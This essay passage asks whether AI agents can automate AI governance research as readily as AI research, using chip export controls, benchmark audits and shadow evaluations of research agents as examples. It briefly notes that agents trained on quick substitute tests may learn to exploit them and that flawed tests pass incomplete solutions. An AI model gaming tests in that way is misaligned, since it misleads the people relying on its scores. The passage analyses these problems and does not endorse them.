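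Reed finds his conclusion reassuring. If AI systems have to work in the real world to become good at most things, progress will be slow and visible, and a data centre full of AI researchers will not suddenly produce a machine that can outwit everyone. But the same premises imply that governance work will lag behind AI research. AI research consists largely of writing and running code, for which records of practice exist, while automating policy advice would have to wait until such records exist for it too.

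If Reed is right, that lag should also be less dangerous, because governments would have more time to respond and more evidence from AI systems in use. This is less reassuring for skills that an agent can practise entirely inside a computer, such as breaking into other computers, because those skills could advance quickly while advice on regulating them lagged behind.

Reed expects the missing data to come from deployment, as companies put AI agents to work and persuade customers to share the records. This would work much better for restaurants than for treaties. Thousands of restaurants open every year, and it is soon clear whether most of them can make money. Even if every foreign ministry used agents and recorded everything the agents did, very few negotiations on AI would finish in any one year.

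The argument also applies to some kinds of governance work better than others. Reed's examples are mostly of people doing things, such as negotiating or running for president, whereas governance researchers mostly write. A legal opinion or a draft law is the work itself, just as a program is, and language models' training data includes a great many of them. Reed counts some legal work among the exceptions, because AI companies do that work for their own purposes and can learn from it. These documents seldom record whether the advice was right, so legal analysis and drafting mainly lack checks. For advice on how a rival government would respond to a new rule, the data usually lacks the situation and the consequence too.

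### Learning only from the path taken

Plentiful feedback does not remove the problem if all of it concerns one course of action. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, study this case with a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. In each period, an agent picks an option from a catalogue, observes the result and revises its beliefs. The model rests on five assumptions, most of them generous to the agents:

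- The catalogue of options and the list of possible consequences may contain trillions of entries, but both are finite.
- The probability of each consequence, given what all the firms choose, never changes.
- Each agent sees its own choices and their consequences. It never sees what would have followed from an option it passed over.
- Each agent starts with a finite set of theories about how its choices lead to consequences. It gives every theory some probability, and at least one theory correctly describes what the agent will go on to observe.
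- Each agent revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the best forecast over a fixed number of future periods.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that, for any margin of error, however small, such a market will almost surely settle into an approximate "self-confirming equilibrium" after a finite time. Each agent then makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and the probability it forecasts for every event along the market's path is within that margin of the true probability. But forecasts about untried options can stay wrong for ever.

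Under Bayes' rule, when an agent chooses option *b* and observes consequence *c*, it multiplies the probability of each theory by the probability that theory assigned to *c*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two theories assign the same probabilities to the consequences of *b* but different ones to the consequences of an option the agent has never tried, the agent multiplies both by the same number each time it chooses *b*. The odds between them therefore stay the same, however many times it observes the consequences of *b*.

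Neshenko and Ryall illustrate this with two firms that can each choose a low, middle or high output. At the start, each firm expects a profit of 837 from low output, 778 from middle and 534 from high. Both choose low output, which keeps the price up, and each earns about 1,013, apart from random noise in the price. Because this is more than they expect from the other outputs, they never try them. Yet if one firm had switched to middle output, it would have earned 1,125. The other firm's profit would have dropped to 844, but that is still more than the 778 it expected from middle output, so it would have had no reason to follow.

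A government could make the same mistake. If it regulated AI models by the amount of computing power used to train them, its analysts would learn how developers responded to that rule. They might become very good at forecasting compliance costs and evasion, and that record would make them look like experts on AI regulation in general. But their experience would not be direct evidence of what would happen if the government licensed particular uses of AI instead.

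In some ways a government is worse off than the agents in the model, which can repeat their choices indefinitely in a world whose rules never change. A government gets only a few attempts while the technology keeps changing, so it may never learn to predict the effects of even its current policy. However, it can watch what happens in countries with other policies, or try a rule on a small scale first. These comparisons are imperfect, because countries differ in many ways besides their AI laws, but they provide some evidence about policies the government did not adopt.

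In Neshenko and Ryall's model, human managers can also suspect that the catalogue is missing something and search for it, which the AI agents cannot do. When a manager adds a new option, learning starts again. But searching costs money, and profits may suffer while the market adjusts. A manager never searches if she thinks the market is at least as likely to collapse into fierce competition as to return to high profits. The more profitable the present arrangement is, the less reason she has to disturb it. An official whose policy seems to be working has a similar reason to leave it alone.

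The model assumes this human advantage, and Neshenko and Ryall leave open whether it will last. They also point out that organisations run entirely by people fall into such traps, citing Repenning and Sterman's work on managers who invest too little in improving their processes because they learn only from the results of what they already do. The theorem is therefore a warning about a way of learning, whether people or machines do it, and is no reason to think that people would choose better policies.

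### What people use instead of practice

Human strategists also lack practice, since no diplomat has negotiated many treaties on advanced AI. They make up for it with history, theory, analogy and apprenticeship. Much of this is written down, and an AI system can use at least that part.

Historical cases are few, so people try to learn a great deal from each. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how organisations interpret rare events. An organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and needs their interpretation to be correct, but these needs can conflict. March and colleagues warn that the methods organisations use guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. A research agent could read far more history than any person, including obscure cases and near misses. It would also read the accepted interpretation of each famous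 case many times, whether or not it was right.

Theory allows people to predict things that have never happened. An economist can predict that a heavy tax on computing power in one country would push some AI training abroad, without having seen such a tax. Language models are trained on the textbooks too, so the dispute is about cases that no existing theory fits. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a debate on this among several scholars. Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy, because it recombines past patterns while strategy requires causal reasoning about futures that have never existed. Felipe Csaszar thinks the answer depends on whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to valuable results.

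The same essay reports one success that fits Csaszar's view. Kumar and colleagues tested predictions against stock-market reactions to company acquisitions and found that machine-learning models could outperform human decision makers. But those models had extensive historical data to learn from, and the market reaction provided a score for each deal. The result therefore does little to answer Felin, whose argument is about cases with no such history.

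Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* that strategists often turn to analogy when data is sparse, and that a badly chosen analogy can mislead them. They tested whether people and eight language models could solve business problems by finding the right analogy. With a hint, reasoning models solved 60% to 80% of the problems, while people solved 10% to 30%. But although the models seldom missed a valid analogy, they often added false ones that seemed coherent. People often overlooked valid analogies but rarely applied wrong ones. Sen and colleagues suggest that models could propose analogies and people could choose among them.

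That division of labour would leave people with much of the difficulty in AI governance. Writers have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, aviation and electricity, and each comparison supports different laws. An agent could make a good case for all three. The researchers could tell which analogies were wrong in the experiment because the business problems had correct solutions, but nobody knows the correct way to govern AI.

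Apprenticeship is harder for an AI system to copy from text. Junior officials sit in on meetings, learn facts that never become public, and hear senior colleagues explain their choices. Ministries could record some of this for an agent to study, if they were willing to let it see confidential material. The records would be useful only if the senior officials had actually learned from their experience. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

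Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions are not highly predictable but are far more predictable than the worst situations, and he warned against trusting stockbrokers who pick individual stocks. AI governance probably offers less opportunity to learn than most corporate decisions, because it has so few completed cases. An apprentice to a senior official, or an AI model trained on the official's decisions, might then acquire the official's confidence without much skill to justify it.

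The shortage of data therefore limits people as well as machines. It is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon far surpass good human analysts at governance than to doubt that it can match them. In AI research, by contrast, agents can keep practising against a score after they have passed the best human result. A governance agent that only matched human analysts could still be very useful, because it could write in an afternoon what takes them weeks, but the extra advice would not necessarily be better. In an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, described in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, people who used a language model took a broader view of a strategic problem but showed no more foresight.

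## The view that many governance subquestions can be checked

One view is that a governance question consists of smaller questions, many of which have answers that an analyst can look up, compute, test or wait for. For example, an analyst can't look up whether the United States should tighten its export controls on AI chips, but can look up which chips the controls cover, calculate whether a particular chip is over the limit, and wait to see whether China retaliates. On this view, research agents could start with these smaller questions, and developers could train agents on them, because the answers can be checked.

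People who hold this view can concede that no check exists for the policy as a whole and that governments cannot rerun history. They can still argue that if researchers spend most of their week reading rules, reconciling figures and following what other governments do, agents could take over much of that work without making any uncheckable judgements.

Pozniak and Sania give a detailed version of the idea in a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul. The paper is about how to evaluate the AI systems that governments use in foreign policy. They do not argue that governance research will keep pace with AI research, so anyone who uses their proposal to support that claim is going beyond their argument.

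### Why foreign policy is hard to evaluate

Pozniak and Sania sort the difficulties into problems of representation, inference and specification. Representation means putting a situation into a form that a computer can score. This is possible for the board game *Diplomacy*, which has a fixed map and fixed rules. Real negotiators can choose from an enormous range of proposals, legal instruments and tactics, so a multiple-choice test of diplomacy leaves out most of what they could do. They can even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules.

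Inference is hard when governments hide or distort evidence, and specification is hard when goals conflict. A legislature can complicate specification further by refusing to ratify an agreement.

The stakes make all this worse. A software company can release an unfinished product and fix whatever breaks, but a government can't do that during a crisis. Governments are also reluctant to admit their mistakes afterwards, and the companies that sell them AI systems have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders learn the least about the most important uses.

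Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for evaluations of AI in foreign policy, screening nearly all by title and abstract. They used keywords to pick candidates and examined the top 1,370 more closely, with help from language models. They found only 12 such papers, about 0.015% of the total. Five dealt with real-world matters, such as bias over territorial disputes or the risk that a model would escalate a crisis. The other seven used stand-ins, mostly *Diplomacy* and games like *Civilization*.

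The figure of 12 may be too low. Pozniak and Sania also examined 500 records that the keywords had excluded and found no relevant papers. But if they drew those records at random, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 0.6% of the excluded records being relevant, or about 470 of roughly 78,600. That many misses is unlikely given how broad the keywords were, but the sample cannot rule it out. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments may run classified evaluations, which no search of public papers would find.

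They also criticize the existing studies. Many reduce a negotiation to one or two measures, such as the price, and ignore whether the agreement lasts. Few test whether a system can build trust or manage a tense exchange. The results also can't be compared on a common scale, because the studies measure things as different as economic gains in a trade negotiation and how long a ceasefire held.

### Tasks small enough to score

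Pozniak and Sania propose that researchers start from the work that officials need done, rather than from a model and a fault to look for in it. For each task, researchers would write a "task card" that describes the scenario, the available evidence and how that evidence might mislead. They would also decide in advance which parts of the answer can be scored directly, which need expert judgment, and which to treat as unresolvable.

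One task is to map the parties to a dispute, with each party's interests and constraints. An evaluator can check whether every entry has a source and whether the agent left out any party. Another is to review a draft agreement and flag obligations and ambiguous clauses, which the evaluator can check against the draft. If the task is to spot signs of escalation, evaluators can count false alarms and see whether events the agent gave a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. An agent can also list policy options, or track whether the parties to an existing agreement are complying with it.

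Most of these checks concern the quality of the work, not its consequences. A list of options can be lawful, well sourced and honest about trade-offs, and still omit the option that would have worked. Pozniak and Sania accept this limit. They argue that nobody can verify the outcome of a diplomatic decision in advance, so evaluators should examine the intermediate steps.

An accountable official would take over again after each task, and people would combine the results. Pozniak and Sania also want researchers to compare officials working alone, models working alone and the two together, partly to see whether officials come to rely too much on the systems. They note that some critics oppose any benchmarking of foreign policy because a score oversimplifies contested political judgements. Pozniak and Sania reply that they would score only bounded tasks under human supervision, and agree that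 ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would be useless.

### The chip export controls as eight questions

The US controls on advanced AI chips show how much of a real policy question can be split up in this way. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, first imposed them on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and some of the equipment for making them. BIS has revised the controls many times since. It extended them to more chips in October 2023 and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It relaxed its policy on some chips in January 2026, and in November 2026 it addressed computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

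A government deciding whether to tighten the controls further would want answers to at least these questions:

| Subquestion | Best available check |
|---|---|
| What does the text cover? | Read the rule. A court can settle disputed wording. |
| Which chips exceed the thresholds? | Calculate from the datasheet, or test the chip. |
| How many restricted chips reached China? | Compare court files, trade records and statistical models. |
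| Who will lobby? | Wait for public statements and filings. |
| Will China retaliate within a year? | Define retaliation, then wait. |
| How far have the controls slowed Chinese developers? | Indirect evidence and expert opinion only. |
| Would another rule have done better? | Check the arithmetic and assumptions of a model. |
| Is the delay worth its cost? | None, beyond consistency with the government's stated aims. |

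An agent that answers the first question can cite a paragraph, and a simple program can confirm that the paragraph exists and contains the quoted words, but their meaning may still be disputed. The October 2023 rule barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Chinese companies then rented time on chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and many in the industry thought this was legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now reads the 2023 wording as having covered such rentals from the start, a position the article openly mocks. An agent asked about rentals in 2024 could have quoted every word of the rule correctly and still not known how BIS would later read it.

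The second question has a definite answer. The controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in the Federal Register (2025) as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform per second. For Nvidia's H200, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Datasheets count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so this figure already includes the 2 in the formula.
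2. Multiplying by the bit length gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
3. The main threshold is 4,800, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out. The H200 has more than three times that, so an exporter needs a licence to send it to China.
4. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies, provided the exporter meets further conditions on supply and security.

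Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. AMD's MI325X is just under the 21,000 threshold. Introl calculates its TPP as 20,800 and National Law Review as 20,919.

An agent could still misclassify the H200. BIS counts a chip's speed on dense matrices, but some chips run faster on sparse ones, which contain many zeros. If the agent used a sparse figure twice as high, it would get 31,664 and wrongly place the chip above the 21,000 threshold. A program that applied the correct formula would catch this mistake. Developers could generate thousands of such exercises from datasheets and successive versions of the rules, and grade the answers automatically. This makes the question nearly as suitable for training as a coding problem.

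The number of restricted chips in China also has a correct answer, but the people who know it best are smugglers. The published figures measure different things:

- Prosecutors in New York allege that one group diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.
- C4ADS, a non-profit that analyses trade records, identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.
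- Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smuggled hardware in China had as much computing capacity as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model.

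The first two figures cover only what investigators found, so the true total should be higher. The others depend on assumptions about what investigators missed. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* gave a much lower figure, less than half of one percent of controlled products, based on recent court cases. The business magazine Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumes smugglers will take 4% of planned US production in 2026, or 276,000 chips. That is about eight times Nvidia's upper limit, although the two percentages may be shares of different totals.

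Researchers could still test an agent on parts of this question by giving it trade records up to a certain date and checking whether it flags companies that prosecutors later charge. A good result would show that the agent finds the kind of smuggling that prosecutors find, but it would show nothing about smuggling that both miss.

Lobbying is easier to follow, since much of it is public. When the Biden administration announced worldwide chip controls in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), said the same day that it was "deeply disappointed". Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided". SIA also submitted formal comments. Comments on the November 2026 rule are due by 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*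 (2026). An agent could therefore list the likely objectors in advance, and within two months a researcher could compare the list with the published comments. This comparison would miss private meetings, which may matter more.

The deadline for the retaliation question is easy to set, but deciding what counts as retaliation is harder. The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so the year ends on 19 November 2027. To support its own chip industry, China already discourages its companies from buying American AI chips, but it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If it withdrew those exceptions next spring, one analyst could call it retaliation and another industrial policy. The question becomes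 checkable if its author writes down a test beforehand, for example that a Chinese ministry announces a new restriction and cites the US rule as the reason. But this narrower test would miss any retaliation that China did not announce as such.

The evidence on how far the controls have slowed Chinese developers is indirect. Expansión reports that by 2025, developers had produced 22 notable AI models entirely in China and trained only two of them on Chinese chips. A researcher can verify that count, but it fits two opposite accounts. Restricted chips may have been easy to get, in which case developers had little reason to switch and the controls did little. Or Chinese chips may have been much worse, in which case developers who couldn't get enough American ones may have fallen far behind. Poe Zhao, founder of a publication on Chinese technology, told the news agency AFP that training on Chinese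 chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Someone could measure that extra effort by training the same model on both kinds of chip. The total delay is harder to measure because it depends on what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access to American hardware.

The seventh question is about a rule that nobody adopted. The Institute for Progress calculated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody had smuggled any, the United States would have ended up with 31 times China's computing capacity. Other researchers can repeat that calculation and change its assumptions. The result depends heavily on the assumption of no smuggling, which a ban alone would not guarantee. Even with a correct ratio of computing power, researchers could not tell from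 it how much further behind Chinese models would be.

Calculation can't answer the last question. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, argued in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Yet when BIS made it easier to sell the H200 to China in January 2026, it also gave American leadership in AI as its reason. An agent can point out this tension but can't settle how much lost revenue a month of delay is worth.

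### Questions that engineers can test

Some governance questions are about whether a device or procedure works, and engineers can answer those by trying it. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm before each shipment to China that the chips perform as the exporter claims. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it selects itself. If 2% of the chips in a large batch were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50), and a sample of 150 would do so 95% of the time. An agent can calculate how large the sample should be, and a laboratory can try the procedure on a batch in which someone has hidden a known number of wrong chips.

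Methods of finding chips after they have left the country can also be tested. Lava, an Israeli security firm, reported in 2026 that it had identified 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. It found them through monitoring software that many data centres leave visible from outside, but it could not tell where the chips physically were. Data-centre operators could measure the method's reliability by setting up servers in known places and counting how many Lava found. Most smugglers would presumably hide the software once they knew about the method, so the test would need to include operators who were trying to avoid detection.

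Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, makes the more ambitious claim that almost every AI model carries a hidden signature of the chip it was trained on. If he is right, inspectors could tell from a published model whether a Chinese company had used restricted hardware. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) takes this from a post on X, so the claim needs independent testing before anyone relies on it. The test is simple to design. One team trains models on several kinds of chip and keeps the records secret, a second tries to identify the chip from the model alone, and a third tries to erase the signature without damaging the model. The error rates would show whether the method was good enough to use as evidence.

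Such tests need an active opponent because real inspectors face people who try to deceive them. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put out replica servers to fool inspectors. An agent working on verification could practise against other agents that try to cheat it, and each round would produce a score. This part of governance research looks much like AI research, and agents may progress about as quickly on both. Even with a reliable detector, it would remain uncertain whether China would agree to inspections or whether American chipmakers would accept the expense.

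### When one unchecked answer decides the recommendation

The main objection is that the checkable parts may be numerous without being decisive. Suppose a government is considering a tighter rule, and agents have answered every checkable question perfectly. They find that the rule covers the intended chips and will cost the country's companies $10 billion in lost profit. Nobody can check how many months the rule will delay Chinese developers, or how much each month is worth to the government. In the simplest model, the net benefit is the number of months times the value of a month, minus the cost. With invented figures, it comes out like this:

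| Delay caused by the rule | If a month is worth $1 billion | If a month is worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −$8 billion | −$4 billion |
| 6 months | −$4 billion | +$8 billion |
| 12 months | +$2 billion | +$26 billion |

A government that values a month of delay at $3 billion should reject the rule if the delay is two months and adopt it if the delay is six. The recommendation changes even though every checked answer stays the same. A more precise cost estimate would not help, because every figure in the table would keep its sign at a cost of $9 billion or $11 billion.

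The uncertainty may be wider than the table allows. Jensen Huang, while he was head of Nvidia, argued that restrictions speed up the growth of Chinese competitors. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters earlier than planned, according to Head Topics. Huawei might have been just as fast without the controls, so this does not prove Huang's point. But if he was right, the delay could eventually turn negative, and the rule would then be a mistake whatever value the government put on a month of delay.

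In other cases, a checked answer is enough to settle the matter. If Chinese companies can legally rent the same chips in Malaysia, a ban on shipping them to China may cause hardly any delay, and no plausible value placed on a month of delay would justify the ban's cost. A careful reader of the 2023 rule could have raised that problem before the data centres were built. BIS had already had to fix a similar weakness. Its 2023 revision added a limit on performance relative to chip area, which was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Agents that search draft rules for such gaps could help governments avoid bad options, even if the agents could not choose among the good ones.

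Recombining the answers can also go wrong even when each one is sound. One agent might estimate the delay assuming that nobody smuggles chips, while another correctly estimates that smugglers will supply half of what developers want. An official who combined the two findings without adjusting the first for smuggling would overstate the rule's benefit. The official could also have split the question badly. A list of subquestions drawn up in October 2022 might have left out rented computing, and even perfect answers to the listed questions would not have revealed the omission.

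Small errors also add up. If each of eight answers has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is about 66%. The risk of an error matters less if the recommendation depends on only one or two of the answers, but someone has to know which ones.

Agents could help by recalculating a recommendation thousands of times with different inputs and reporting which ones change it, as the table does on a small scale. Two teams could also combine the same set of answers separately, and any difference between their recommendations would show where judgement had affected the result. Neither exercise can confirm that a recommendation is right, because both start from a list of questions that may be incomplete, and two teams with similar training may make the same mistake.

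Another risk is that a briefing with seven well-sourced chapters and one guess will seem more reliable than the guess alone, even if its conclusions all depend on the guess. Pozniak and Sania want evaluators to reward systems that bring out trade-offs and preserve uncertainty, which would partly counteract this. But an official with only an afternoon to read the briefing may still prefer a version with a clear answer.

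Governance research has checks for legal reading, chip classification and the testing of inspection methods, but it largely lacks one for the step from those findings to a recommendation. This limits what agents could take over. It does not make splitting questions into subquestions worse than present practice, because officials also combine findings without a check, and their findings are often weaker.

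## The view that AI research is also hard to check

AI research also has a difficult step between findings and a recommendation. An agent can learn within an hour whether a change to the training code lowered a small model's error. But nobody may know whether the idea behind the change was good until other researchers have built on it, or until a company has spent heavily on training a large model with it. On this view, it is unfair to compare chip export controls, one of the hardest questions in governance, with the error of a small model, one of the easiest questions in AI research. It would be fairer to compare export controls with the question of which research programme should get a laboratory's next 10,000 chips.

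*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that AI research in general is hard to check. Research can be valuable because it enables other research or because it is useful to society, and the only dependable way to test either is to wait. Earlier results in AI research can easily mislead, because researchers can accidentally train a model on the test questions or pick a benchmark that makes their method look better than it is. One of the essay's examples is the ranking of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Developers can't wait for the next big training run to test each idea, so they have to train agents on quicker substitute tests, which the agents may learn to exploit.

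The essay is about whether AI can automate safety research and doesn't discuss governance. It also concedes that feedback is faster in machine learning than in most fields, and that researchers can try a method on several benchmarks to evaluate it more fully.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick promising questions and approaches before the results are in. Daniel Paleka, in his 2025 notes *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, considers taste central to what is hard to automate in AI research, because nobody really knows how to train for it. He expects companies to try reinforcement learning on the whole process, from idea through code and experiment to result. Each run of that process takes a long time and gives only one signal to learn from.

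Many of the jobs around that path have quick feedback. Paleka lists turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing minor faults, looking for bugs, spotting anomalies in data, and flagging runs that go wrong. Developers can generate scored examples of these jobs, or record what their own researchers type and train a model to imitate it. He therefore expects large gains well before any agent can do research alone, and getting results faster also helps researchers find out sooner which ideas were bad.

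Taste develops slowly in people too, though probably not as slowly as judgement about policy. Suppose a researcher starts four projects a year and learns two years later whether each was worthwhile. After 20 years she has about 70 results to learn from, while an analyst of AI laws who sees one result every four years has five.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research using what they call shadow evaluations (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

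The two questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether changes to a language model's parameters could measure and control its personality traits. The second was how to build a detector that would warn when a model for tabular data was losing accuracy because new data differed from the old. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for experiments, and access to the open web.

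The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents went wrong after those hypotheses did badly in small tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, often on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more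 than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of self-review and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the agents responded to the objections by adding caveats, and when an outside reviewing tool was more lenient, they gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. They can't say whether they had one, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

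A second run of the detector question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, failed in similar ways. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and companies have since released stronger models. The results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at engineering than at research judgement, but weak evidence about how long that difference will last.

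The usual alternative to such grading is peer review, which is cheaper and much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. AI research on open-ended questions therefore depends on expert opinion much as governance research does.

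Experts are still better placed to judge work in AI research than in governance. Nguyen wrote in his review that he knew from his own experience in the field that the signals the agent had tried do not work. A think tank could also run a shadow evaluation by giving an agent the question behind an unpublished report on AI treaties and asking the people who wrote the report to grade the answer. They could judge the argument and the sources, but they would not have tried out the proposed treaty.

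### Errors in the automatic checks

Programming should be the best-checked part of AI research, but even there the checks have turned out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and a program runs tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the faults OpenAI found when it reviewed the set again.

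OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. OpenAI also found leakage, since every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

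OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, models that pass 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests accept incomplete solutions.

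Tests can also accept code that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by AI models. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they did not know who had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its changes approved would therefore get 50%.

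Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some of the refused changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke something else in the program.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study also dated from late 2025. The study shows that a test score can differ widely from the judgement of the people who maintain the code. That judgement is itself noisy, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

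### How AI research got its scores

AI research was not always easy to check. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace how the field has evaluated its work, using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. For its first three decades, the field consisted of rival schools that could not agree on what intelligence was or what would count as progress. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave a few leading researchers millions of dollars with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and relied on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other researchers reacted.

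Funding ran short in the 1980s, after the field had failed to deliver what it promised. In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard, and the program with the most correct words would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and a year later it won decisively. Counting correct words was a crude measure that ignored meaning and treated every word as equally important, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

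*More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts that the scores also let researchers improve their systems step by step, without waiting for occasional evaluations. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no particular results, and a later one when it made measurable scores a condition of funding.

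Koch and Peterson argue that this had a downside, because benchmarks rewarded accurate prediction above other qualities, such as being easy to explain or needing little data. Once a paper's importance depended on beating the best score, the safest career choice was to make small improvements to the leading method. Their publication counts show that work on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, surged from 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated. Faster chips and larger datasets also favoured deep learning, so benchmarks don't fully explain the shift.

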